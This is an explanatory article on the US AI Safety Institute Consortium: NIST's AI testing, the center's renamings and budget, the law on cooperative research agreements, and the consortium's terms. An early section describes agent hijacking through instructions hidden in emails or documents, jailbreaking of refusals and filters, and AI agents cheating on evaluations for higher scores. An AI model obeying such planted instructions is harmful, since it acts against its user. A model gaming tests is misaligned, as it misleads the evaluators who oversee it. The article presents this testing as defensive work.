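# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium: research agreements instead of contracts for government AI testing

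## Government AI testing at NIST and where the consortium fits

The AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on ways to test artificial intelligence. NIST founded it in 2023 as part of a new testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, which examines the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Members contribute staff time, data, software and other resources under a research agreement, and NIST is not allowed to pay them for any of it.

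### What testing an AI model involves

The abilities of a large AI model emerge in training instead of being programmed one by one, so the main way to learn what a finished model can do is to try it. In a capability evaluation, the tester gives the model many tasks whose results a person or a program can check, and counts the successes. In a March 2026 briefing for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) described automated evaluations of skill in software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning, and a separate set for national security that covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The abilities in the national security set are "dual-use." For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program can help an engineer repair it or an intruder exploit it. A count of successes can also mislead, and the center has published research on how AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by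 themselves) try to cheat on standard evaluations to get a higher score.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave so they can find its weaknesses before an attacker does. One such attack is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a document, and an agent that reads the file for its user follows those instructions instead of the user's. To study this, the center's staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They later built a system that searches for attacks automatically with an evolutionary method, which tries many attacks, keeps and varies the ones that work best, and tries again. The staff measure how much of this effort a model withstands before an attack succeeds. They prefer that measure because, as NIST told its advisers, security benchmarks often make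 models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts.

Testing safeguards is a special case of red-teaming. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block dangerous answers. Testers try to get around both, which is called jailbreaking. A model may contain harmful knowledge but reliably refuse to share it, so to assess the danger, testers have to measure the knowledge and the refusals separately. Ordinary terms of service can forbid jailbreaking, so the center asks developers to waive them.

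This testing takes resources that a government laboratory may not have. Testers need access to the model, preferably before its public release, while the developer can still fix any problems they find. They need specialists who understand machine learning and, for some tests, virology or network intrusion as well. NIST borrows some of that expertise from other agencies, including the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, through a task force that the center chairs. Testers also need test sets, and the good ones are often private, because questions that circulate online end up in training data and a model may then have seen the answers. Finally, they need computing power, since a single score can require many runs of a large model.

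### A measurement laboratory and its testing center

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, describes itself as the country's lead agency for measurement science and standards (NIST, 2026). Most of what it produces is voluntary guidance, including its best-known work on AI before the consortium, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide for organizations managing the risks of their AI systems. NIST does not license AI models and cannot compel developers to submit them for testing.

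The testing center has the same limits. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks "voluntary agreements" with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in Transformer, says the center has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them. The article's main example is the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. The center had apparently tested the technology a few days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

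The center has had three names in three years:

- November 1, 2023: The government announced the US AI Safety Institute at an international summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom, according to NIST (2023).
- February 7, 2024: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, as NIST (2024) noted in a bulletin.
- June 3, 2025: Her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, pointed out that the word "safety" had gone. The center stayed inside NIST and, as CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported, was to go on evaluating AI systems.
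- Autumn 2026: It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change falls between September 4, when ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates private standards in the United States, still used the old name, and October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one.

The newest name almost certainly comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. "Super intelligence" in the center's title therefore covers ordinary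 AI systems as well as the hypothetical machines, smarter than any human, that researchers usually mean by the term.

The center is allocated only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer calculated a 2026 budget of about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and put the British institute's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

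The center also lacks a permanent leader. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the center's leadership had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

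The center stopped publishing assessments of how safely particular AI systems performed, and Congress began asking about them in August. In early December 2026, though, NIST was still inviting comments on a new draft from the center about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The same Associated Press story was therefore too broad in describing the center as having stopped publishing its research.

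### Three ways to get outside help

An agency with more work than staff can get outside help in roughly three ways, two of which are procurement contracts and grants. Under a procurement contract, the agency specifies a product or service for its own use, suppliers compete under the acquisition rules, and the winner must deliver what the contract describes in return for payment. Under a grant, the agency pays a university or nonprofit to pursue some public purpose, and the recipient has more freedom in how it does the work. NIST does fund outside work on AI, including through an award it announced to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, for AI centers, one of them devoted to manufacturing productivity.

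The remaining way is for the government to share the research with an outside party without paying it. The usual instrument is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal law allows a government laboratory to sign with an outside party. Each side contributes people, equipment, data or knowledge. The outside party may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the outside party.

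Suppose the testing center wants a set of tasks that test whether a model can break into a computer network. If it buys the set, it writes a specification, chooses among bids and receives the tasks on an agreed date. If it makes a grant, it supports a university group that studies such tests and learns from whatever the group publishes. Under a CRADA, it might find a company that already has a private set of tasks, use that set in its own evaluations, and give back an improved version. This last case is close to real practice, since NIST listed access to private benchmarks and the ability to share versions the center has improved among the benefits of such agreements.

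### Why NIST chose the unpaid route

The consortium grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. By NIST's account, its tasks under the order included writing a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and guidance on watermarking and authenticating content made by people and machines. They also included creating benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. NIST expected to "rely heavily on engagement with industry" and other interested groups to carry out these tasks.

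On November 2, three days after the order, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), inviting organizations to join. NIST stated that it wanted the members' "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the order's requirements.

An agreement without payment needs no new budget for the members' work, and NIST could offer everybody one standard text instead of running a competition for each task. Much of what NIST lacked was also hard to buy, because a handful of companies had the most advanced models and the experience of building them. NIST hoped these companies would bring models and data along with their experts. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, so it has an effect only if companies adopt it, and a company that has helped write a testing method is more likely to use it.

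Under this arrangement, NIST had less control over what it received than a buyer that tells suppliers what it wants. NIST asked each applicant to state in a letter of interest what role it would play, what expertise it would bring and which products, data or services it would use. The notice listed nine lines of work for the consortium and broad areas where help was welcome, from red-teaming to economic analysis, but each member decided what to offer. NIST did not guarantee that it would use what a member proposed.

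### The consortium

Raimondo announced the consortium's first members in February 2024. There were more than 200, and NIST said they included developers of advanced AI systems and hardware, large companies and startups, academic teams, civil society groups and representatives of professions that use AI. According to MeriTalk, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and state and local governments are members. Their first job was to help with the tasks in Biden's 2023 order, including guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarking synthetic content. On May 29, 2026, NIST gave the consortium its present name and expanded its purpose beyond measurement to include promoting American AI and its adoption. It also set up six task groups, one of which revives earlier work on chemical and biological security. By then NIST cited a 2020 statute, a 2025 executive order and the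 Trump administration's AI Action Plan as the consortium's basis, instead of Biden's order. NIST only partly applied that autumn's change of vocabulary to the consortium. In October its application page described a measurement science for "super intelligence" under a heading that still read "NIST AI Consortium".

The consortium works on testing methods and does not judge individual models. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives the exact wording that members may use in public about their role, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". When the testing center examines a model before its release, it does so under a separate agreement with the developer.

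Three questions remain about using unpaid research agreements. What did the members deliver that a testing agency could use? How fast could NIST admit them, given that it asked for their help partly because the work was urgent? And what does testing require that these agreements can't provide?

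## Why a cooperative research agreement is not a purchase

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can look much like a procurement contract, because in both an agency and a company sign a document listing work to be done, and the agency may get something it needed. Federal law distinguishes the two by their purpose and forbids the government to pay its research partner under a CRADA (15 U.S.C. § 3710a). This distinction let NIST admit hundreds of consortium members without holding a competition. However, an agreement that is really a purchase does not qualify as a CRADA, even if the parties call it one.

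### Where the CRADA comes from

Congress laid the groundwork for cooperative research agreements in the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980. In the act's opening findings, which are still in the U.S. Code, Congress said that universities and federal laboratories make many discoveries, but that putting them to use depends largely on business and labor. It called for more cooperation between these groups, including joint research projects and exchanges of staff.

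The 1980 act did little to close the gap. Judge Roth (1993), in *Chem Service, Inc. v. Environmental Monitoring Systems Laboratory-Cincinnati*, an appeals court ruling on CRADAs, used a 1986 Senate report to trace the history. The government then had more than 700 laboratories, which had produced some 28,000 patents, but industry used only a very small share of those patents. Many laboratories had no clear legal authority to do joint research with companies, and they often assumed they could not.

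The Federal Technology Transfer Act of October 1986 created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress let agencies delegate the power to sign CRADAs to the director of each laboratory, because the Senate committee thought that laboratories had to be able to act for themselves. By the 105th Congress (1997–1998), federal laboratories had signed more than 5,000 CRADAs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*.

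When Congress passed the statute in 1986, it mainly wanted companies to bring to market inventions that sat unused in government laboratories. In the AI consortium, contributions go largely the other way, from companies to a government laboratory. The statute allows this, but the consortium fits it less closely than the agreements Congress had in mind.

### The definition, part by part

A CRADA needs at least one federal laboratory and at least one non-federal party. The U.S. Code lists companies, universities and other nonprofits, foundations, and state and local governments as possible partners, and adds the catch-all "other persons". For this purpose, a laboratory is a facility that devotes a substantial part of its work to research, development or engineering by federal employees, and NIST qualifies. The definition of a CRADA also allows several partners at once, so a consortium needs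 no special legislation.

The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property "or other resources". It may charge the partner for them or provide them free. The partner may contribute any of these, and also funds.

A cooperative research agreement differs from a purchase because the government cannot pay the other party. The statute lets the government contribute resources "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The government laboratory can, however, receive money from those parties, keep it, spend it on the joint work and use it to hire people who do not count against the agency's staffing limits.

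In an Army CRADA over an energy bar, money moved in the permitted direction, from the company to the government. The Army's Natick research center had developed the HooAH! bar for soldiers. In January 2004 it signed a five-year CRADA with D'Andrea Brothers, a company that wanted to improve the bar and sell it to the public. Under the terms described in *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. The United States* (Firestone, 2010), the company received an exclusive license to the trademark for commercial sales and owed the center 4 percent of its gross revenue. The company later sued, claiming among other things that the center had sabotaged its sales to the military. It sought $3 million for its investment and several million more for lost sales. The military bought its energy bars from other suppliers through ordinary procurement contracts, not through the CRADA.

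The definition also requires the parties to put their resources toward "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission, so a general promise to help each other would not be enough. In the consortium, the research plan attached to the agreement specifies the work, and measuring the abilities of AI systems fits NIST's mission well.

The definition excludes procurement contracts and "cooperative agreements". The second term is confusing because a CRADA is an agreement to cooperate. In federal law, though, a cooperative agreement is a kind of funding that resembles a grant, except that the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. The similar terms confused the Senate committee, which wrote in its report that most of the new arrangements would be cooperative agreements. Senator Slade Gorton had to explain on the Senate floor that the report had left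 out the word "not".

### Choosing partners without bids

When a federal agency buys something, it must generally follow the competition rules in the Competition in Contracting Act and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchases. These rules apply to procurement contracts, and a true CRADA is not one, so a laboratory can approach a single company, accept the first suitable partner or admit everyone who qualifies. As Roth put it, the 1986 act "does not require the government to solicit bids for a CRADA".

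Some selection rules apply, but they are much looser. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory director must give "special consideration" to small businesses and to consortia that include them. The director must also prefer business units located in the United States that agree to manufacture any products using inventions from the joint work substantially in the United States. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director considers whether that foreign government lets American organizations sign similar agreements with its own laboratories. Congress set no scoring system and did not require the director to explain the choice to rejected applicants. The manufacturing preference has little bearing on a consortium that mostly writes test methods and guidance.

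The main check on CRADAs is inside the government. An agency head can reserve the power to veto or change them, but each agreement must then allow 30 days for the review. An agency head who vetoes an agreement must give the laboratory written reasons. Agencies must also keep a record of every agreement and review their conflict-of-interest rules, with particular attention to current or former employees who negotiate CRADAs.

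### Inventions and confidential data

The statute also sets default terms for what the work produces, and the consortium agreement changes some of them. If the partner's employee alone makes an invention, the partner may keep it. In return, the government normally receives a permanent, free, worldwide license to use it for research or other government purposes.

If a laboratory employee helped make an invention, the laboratory may license it or transfer it to the partner. It must offer the partner the option of an exclusive license within a field of use agreed in advance, though the partner may have to pay for it. If there are several partners, the laboratory must offer them rights that together add up to that exclusive license. Dividing the rights this way is workable for three companies with separate markets, but much harder for 200 organizations, some of them direct competitors.

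The government keeps a free license to these inventions too. If it has given a partner exclusive rights, it can make the partner license someone else in exceptional circumstances, such as when the partner is not meeting a health or safety need or has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. The partner can appeal.

The rules on data matter more for AI testing, which relies on private test sets. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from a partner, and this protection has no set end date. Information that the joint research produces has weaker protection. The laboratory may withhold it for up to five years after its development, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if it would have been confidential had it come from the partner. In 2021 Congress allowed up to 30 years for information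 about technologies that may need that long to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.

Suppose a company brings a private set of virology questions to a CRADA. If the questions qualify as confidential business information, NIST has to protect them indefinitely. If NIST and the company write a new set together, NIST may protect it for up to five years but does not have to. Most AI benchmarks stop being useful sooner than that, so the limit would seldom cause trouble.

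A partner can go to court over these promises, because a CRADA is a binding contract even though it is not a purchase. Spectrum Sciences, a supplier of equipment for assembling munitions, had a CRADA with the Air Force. The Air Force later published a request for bids, and a competitor won the contract. Spectrum sued, claiming that the Air Force had released its proprietary information. According to Department of Energy slides on the case, the existence of a valid contract was "essentially uncontested". The dispute also shows a risk for companies that help an agency work out what it needs, because they still have to compete for the sale when the agency buys the product.

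### The supplier who said the research was a purchase

In 1993, a federal appeals court considered a complaint that an agency had used a CRADA to get something it would otherwise have had to buy. The case concerned reference materials, substances with precisely known properties that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a repository of them for testing toxic and hazardous substances.

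In 1989 the EPA awarded a company called NSI a contract, under the normal procurement rules, to help run the repository. NSI was to produce, test and distribute the materials. In January 1991 the EPA's Cincinnati laboratory signed a CRADA with NSI that also provided for producing materials for the repository. It signed similar agreements with two other firms, Ultra Scientific and Spex Industries, in the following months.

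Before the CRADA, the EPA gave the materials away to federal laboratories and outside users. Under the CRADA, the EPA and its associated users would get a year's supply free, and after that NSI could sell the materials and pay the EPA a percentage of its receipts.

Chem Service, which sold competing chemical standards and had no CRADA, sued in February 1992. It argued that making and selling chemicals with existing technology was not research or development, and that the EPA had used the agreements to make a purchase outside the competition rules. It also argued that letting the partners market the materials was a hidden way of funding them, which the one-way rule forbids.

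The trial court dismissed the suit without deciding whether these claims were correct. It reasoned that Congress had passed the 1986 act to make the country more competitive, not to protect individual companies from domestic rivals, so Chem Service had no standing (the right to bring the case).

The appeals court disagreed. Roth pointed to the end of the definition, which says that a CRADA may not be a procurement contract. With that exclusion, Congress had tied the 1986 act to the procurement laws, which do protect companies that might have bid. The earlier contract and the CRADA were also similar enough to raise "a substantial question" about whether the laboratory was using the CRADA to get around the procurement laws. All three judges agreed that Chem Service could sue on this point.

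The court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the disputed sections were really procurement contracts. At this stage it had to take Chem Service's allegations as true, and it did not find that the EPA had broken the law. It also left open whether supplying a partner with goods to sell amounts to giving it funds. If it does, an agency could break the ban on payment by handing over anything the partner can easily turn into money.

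Still, the ruling gives agencies two reasons to be careful. A competitor can challenge a doubtful CRADA in court even if it never applied to join. The court also considered the disputed sections, not only each agreement as a whole, so an agency cannot assume that real research in one part of a CRADA will excuse a purchase in another.

Chem Service lost on a separate claim. The EPA had signed a memorandum of understanding with a private accreditation body about technical specifications for reference materials, and Chem Service said the EPA was certifying its rivals' products without holding them to those specifications. Two judges found no statute that gave Chem Service standing to challenge this, while the third would have let the claim proceed. The memorandum was therefore harder for an outsider to challenge than the CRADA, because no statute comparable to the exclusion in the CRADA's definition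 applied to it.

### Protests to the Government Accountability Office

A company that objects to a federal contract award can usually file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, for less than a lawsuit would cost. In GAO's *Spire Corporation* decision (1994), a company had protested a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

Spire had held a cooperative agreement with the Navy since 1988. The agreement let Spire use a Navy-owned ion implanter, a machine that hardens the surfaces of parts such as aircraft components, in exchange for giving the Navy 1,750 hours of operating time over five years. In August 1994 the Navy told Spire to pack up the machine because the Navy had signed an agreement with another firm, Implant Sciences. Spire protested that the Navy should have held a competition.

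GAO dismissed the protest because Spire waited too long to argue that the Navy had violated the 1986 act. The Navy told Spire on August 29 that the new agreement was a CRADA under that act. Spire then had ten working days to raise the argument, but did not do so until October 14. Its earlier, general objection to cooperative agreements did not count, because GAO held that CRADAs and cooperative agreements have different legal requirements.

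The decision still explains that a timely protest would have to show that the 1986 act did not permit the agency to use a CRADA. GAO read the act rather strictly, writing that a CRADA is generally proper only when its purpose is to transfer technology from a federal laboratory to an outside party, for specified research that the two carry out together.

GAO's strict wording, read literally, would be awkward for the AI consortium, because so much of the expertise comes from the members. NIST could answer that it also shares its test methods and measurement expertise with them. It could add that the definition of a CRADA does not mention technology transfer, and that Congress listed joint research among the forms of cooperation it wanted. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the military's buyers, takes the broader view, and its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* lists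 collaborative research, testing and evaluation among the proper uses, alongside technology transfer. The broader reading seems better, and GAO did not need its strict wording to dismiss the protest, which was late.

GAO takes a similar approach to other agreements that are not procurement contracts. In a 1995 dispute over solar-cell research, it explained that it generally refuses to review them unless the agency has used one where the law required a procurement contract. GAO repeated this in 2006, when it also dismissed a company's protest of NASA's funded agreements with SpaceX and another rocket firm.

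The exception does not help an organization whose only complaint is that the agency chose someone else. *GAO Affirms No Jurisdiction over Post-Award Cooperative Agreement Challenges* (2020), by the law firm Wiley, describes a 2020 case in which a small business argued that the State Department had ignored its own published criteria in awarding a cooperative agreement. GAO would not hear the case. By the same logic, GAO would not review NIST's decision to turn an organization away from the consortium, though a company that sells AI testing could at least argue that NIST should have bought the work.

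Courts may be growing more willing to review such agreements. In February 2025, in a suit brought by the defense company Raytheon, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims concluded that the court can hear bid protests over "other transactions", which are flexible military agreements outside the normal procurement rules. The ruling does not cover CRADAs. The judge reasoned that spending billions of taxpayer dollars "cannot evade judicial scrutiny", which applies less strongly where the government pays its partner nothing.

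### A working test

The legal distinction depends on the agreement's principal purpose. The U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* (2021) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when that purpose is to acquire property or services, "by purchase, lease, or barter", for the government's direct benefit or use.

The word "barter" means that an agreement can be a purchase even if no money changes hands, so an agency can't show that its agreement is a CRADA just by obeying the ban on paying its partner. For example, a laboratory that gives a company computing time in exchange for a finished testing service has bought that service by barter.

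The test therefore depends on whom the work is mainly for and what each side gives the other. An agreement looks like a CRADA if both sides put resources into answering a research question and both can use the answer. It looks like a purchase if one side delivers a finished product or routine service that the agency wants for itself. Under *Chem Service*, it is also a warning sign if the work uses only existing technology or if the agency used to buy the same thing under a contract.

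The first part of the test is harder to apply than it seems, because every proper CRADA benefits the government to some extent, and the law even requires the work to fit the laboratory's mission. The test therefore has to depend on the *principal* purpose, which is easier to identify in cases at either extreme than in those between them.

A clear example of a CRADA would be a project in which the testing center and a university study how well a test of agent hijacking in a simulated office predicts attacks on real office software. The university supplies three researchers and a collection of attacks, and the center supplies its simulated office, two engineers and computing time. They run the same attacks in both settings, compare the results and publish a better test that anyone can use. This is joint research because nobody knows the answer beforehand, both sides do part of the work, and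 the university gets a result it can build on. The center will use the improved test too, but it did not order a product.

Now suppose the center needs someone to red-team ten AI models every month for a year. A security company that already sells this service to banks agrees to use its standard method and send the center a confidential report within five days of each test. In exchange, the center lets the company use $300,000 worth of computing time for its other customers. The center is buying a routine service for its own use and paying with computing time instead of cash, so it needs a procurement contract. If it signed a CRADA instead, a rival red-teaming firm could bring much the same complaint as Chem Service did.

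Even without the computing time, the second case would not be research. The company would be giving the government a routine service for free, which raises a separate problem under federal budget law.

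## What the consortium agreement requires of members and of NIST

A CRADA has to be joint research, so each side's commitments matter. NIST set out the consortium's commitments in a template dated December 2023, two months before it announced the first members, and every member that can legally sign a CRADA accepts the same text. Members owe little effort and almost no money under it, but they accept limits on what they may own, publish and say in public. For some organizations, those limits are a far greater burden than the fee.

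### Effort, control and exit

Each member must make an intellectual contribution to the research, so an organization can't just pay the fee and read the results. NIST also expects each member to take part in at least one of the working groups that carry out the research plan. LF AI & Data, a foundation for open-source AI software, had its own members in all five groups.

A member promises only "reasonable efforts" on this work. It has to try in good faith, with the staff and equipment it can sensibly spare, but it does not break the agreement just because the work runs late or fails. NIST therefore can't insist on a fixed number of hours, or on a finished test set by a certain date, as it could under a procurement contract.

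The contributions that NIST lists on its application page include expertise in fields from security flaws to psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities and traits), models and data, infrastructure for joint projects, and rooms for workshops. Members sign the same agreement text whether they host a conference or supply an AI model.

Under the 2026 terms, as NIST explains them to members, an organization must name every person who takes part, including anyone who helps only informally or briefly, and even a colleague who runs an experiment at the office and never meets anyone from NIST. To add a person, the member must amend its agreement, and the newcomer can't start until NIST has returned the signed copy. A large company can assign someone to this paperwork, but in a small firm the researcher who should be running the experiment may have to do it.

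Steering committees help direct the research, but NIST's consortium manager makes the final decision. The consortium has hundreds of members, many of them competitors, so someone has to be able to settle disagreements about which test to develop first. NIST can also change the terms for all members at once. The manager can choose which test a working group will develop, but can't make any particular member build it.

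The agreement runs until January 15, 2029, and either side can leave earlier by giving 30 days' notice. This makes joining a small risk for a member, but it also means that a company supplying NIST with an essential dataset could leave a month after a disagreement, perhaps in the middle of an experiment.

Each member that signs a CRADA pays NIST $1,000 a year, and NIST pays the members nothing.

### How information moves

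The agreement treats the private material that a member already has differently from the results of the joint research.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) uses a similar template for its own consortia. It defines "proprietary information" as scientific, business or financial information that may contain trade secrets and that the member developed entirely at private expense. The information loses this status if it becomes public through no fault of NIST, if NIST already had it or works it out independently, or if the member gives it to a third party who has no duty to keep it confidential.

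Under the template for the cybersecurity consortia, NIST and the member agree not to disclose proprietary information to each other. This works when companies are connecting finished products in a laboratory, but it would badly hamper AI testing, which depends on private test sets. The AI consortium agreement therefore allows members to share proprietary information but does not require them to.

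The protection for trade secrets in the U.S. Code binds only the government, not a rival in the same working group. A careful member would show private material only to NIST, or get a separate confidentiality agreement before showing it to anyone else. It would also leave such material out of its letter of interest when applying, because NIST warns applicants that it will not treat anything in the letter as proprietary.

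Members have much less choice about sharing results. They and NIST exchange all the results of the joint research, so a member can't keep a finding to itself even if it is embarrassing or commercially valuable. This requirement doesn't cover research that a member does on its own, outside the research plan, but the boundary can be hard to draw. Suppose a developer's staff try out a working group's draft test on a model the company has not released. The score shows whether the test works, which makes it look like a result of the joint research, but competitors could also use it to judge how good the new model is. Before running the test, the company would do well to agree with NIST on whether it must share the score.

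The agreement also requires members to hold back their results until NIST has published the collective results, and it sets a 30-day review period for publications. Such a period normally gives the other party time to spot confidential information in a draft. The embargo is sensible too, since it stops one member from presenting its part of an experiment as the whole group's finding. But NIST decides when to publish, and if it is slow, a member may have a finished result that it can't publish, in a field where a test can be out of date within a year.

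In its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), NIST promised work that would be "open and transparent". That promise fits the finished guidance, which anyone can read, better than the daily work. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, the journalist Todd Feathers used the Freedom of Information Act to ask NIST for the agendas and minutes of the steering committee and the working groups. NIST has completed the request, though it may not have released everything he wanted. Members should still assume that what they say in a meeting could become public this way, unless one of the act's exemptions applies, such as the one for trade secrets.

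Article 4.6 deals separately with national security, which matters more when the testing center examines particular models.

### Nobody owns the inventions

Under the agreement's most unusual rule, inventions from the joint research go into the public domain, where anyone may use them free of charge, including companies that never joined the consortium.

This replaces the usual CRADA terms on ownership and exclusive licenses. The statute requires NIST to offer the license option, so the member formally declines it when signing. The NCCoE's template has the same arrangement and extends it to copyright, so neither side may claim copyright in anything it writes for the project. This matters for testing because copyright is the usual protection for software and for collections of questions.

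If a working group discovers a way to tell whether a test's questions were in a model's training data, no member can patent the method. Once NIST publishes it, a company outside the consortium can sell a product that uses it, and the member whose researcher had the idea has no claim to the income.

The rule makes sense because it means NIST doesn't have to divide exclusive rights among hundreds of members, and because a voluntary testing method will not spread far if every user needs a license from one of the companies that helped write it.

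The drawback is that members have a reason to withhold their best ideas. In the NCCoE's wording, the rule applies to what people conceive while doing the joint work, so a company with a promising method can develop it on its own, apply for a patent, and only then discuss it in a working group. NIST gains most from the rule when a member never planned to sell the idea.

### Risk and publicity

Both sides provide their contributions "as is", without any warranty. If a university supplies 500 test questions and 40 of the answer keys turn out to be wrong, NIST can ask for corrections but has no warranty to enforce. A buyer would normally want a warranty, but it matters less in a research project, where finding such errors is part of the work. NIST still has to check donated material before relying on it.

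The agreement also has an indemnity clause, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Federal budget law generally stops agencies from making open-ended promises of this kind, so in a CRADA the outside party makes the promise. State law also limits what many state universities can promise to cover, so this clause can be a bigger obstacle for them than the fee. The NCCoE's template has no indemnity clause.

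Members get little freedom to advertise. The 2026 terms allow a fixed text, provided by NIST, in which the member states that it "is collaborating with" NIST in the consortium to establish a new science of measurement that will identify proven methods for promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The text also contains the disclaimer about evaluating commercial products, a statement ruling out any endorsement, and references to two Federal Register notices.

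NIST tells members not to make any further public statements and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. Members may reshare NIST's posts. A member that wants to publish an opinion article about the consortium must send NIST the draft for review by its public affairs office.

Without NIST's clearance rule for public statements, a security company could hint to customers that the government had approved its product. But the rule covers far more than false endorsements. Read literally, it would stop a member from saying publicly, without clearance, that its working group had not met for six months. Outsiders trying to judge the consortium's output will hear less from its members than they would from those of a typical academic collaboration.

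The announcements from 2024 kept less strictly to the official wording. MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, used wording close to the official text, except that the aim in 2024 was to promote "trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use". It also said that few organizations were better suited to lead the development of standard ways to measure AI safety, a claim that would need NIST's approval under the 2026 terms.

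### What joining would cost a ten-person firm

A hypothetical ten-person firm that tests AI models for paying clients joins in February 2024 and stays until the agreement ends in January 2029. If it pays $1,000 on joining and on each anniversary, it makes five payments, totaling $5,000.

The firm's staff time costs much more. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, and works 2,000 hours, an hour of staff time costs $125. A lawyer might also spend 20 hours on the agreement at $400 an hour. If the firm takes an active part, a senior researcher might give the consortium 200 hours a year, about half a day a week, and a colleague might spend another 80 hours running experiments. If it does only the acceptable minimum, one person might join a two-hour call each month.

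| Cost over the full term | Active member | Minimal member |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Staff time | $173,000 | $15,000 |
| Legal review | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $186,000 | $28,000 |

For the active firm, the fee is less than 3 percent of the total. The estimate for staff time is probably too high, because the consortium was not equally busy throughout. In July 2026 NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which implies that they had slowed. The gap between the two columns is still large, even though both firms could plausibly claim to have made reasonable efforts.

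Suppose the firm's main asset is a private set of 1,200 questions about hacking. It need not show these to anyone, and it can also withhold its reports to clients, its pricing and the methods it developed before joining. To help without exposing the whole set, it could share 50 of the questions with NIST as proprietary information.

If the firm's researcher instead writes 100 new questions for a working group, the firm should expect competitors to be able to use them for free. It has to share what it learns from trying them out, and it can't publish those results before NIST does. It should also assume that its rivals in the working group will learn something about how it designs tests, which no intellectual property clause can prevent.

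In return, the firm learns early what NIST considers a good test and may be able to influence that view. Its staff meet potential clients, and it can use one approved paragraph on its website. Whether this is worth $186,000 depends mainly on whether NIST's methods are widely adopted. If clients start asking for tests that follow them, a firm that helped write the methods has an advantage. Otherwise, it has spent about 1,400 hours of skilled work on guidance that few people use.

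### The fees against the testing center's budget

The membership fees are too small to pay for a testing program. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports more than 290 members in December 2024. If 290 members each pay $1,000 a year, NIST collects $290,000 annually. The actual total is probably a little lower, because organizations that can't sign a CRADA join under a different agreement and don't owe the fee.

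The testing center's allocation is $10 million a year, so the fees equal at most about 2.9 percent of it. At the $250,000 per employee assumed above, they would pay for one employee. Their share would be smaller if Congress gave the center more money, as some members want. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The fees would equal at most about 1.5 percent of $20 million and 0.3 percent of $100 million.

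At the launch in February 2024, VentureBeat reported that it was unclear how the government would fund the new institute, and that a group of senators had asked for $10 million to set it up. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, told the site that the institute was "an unfunded mandate".

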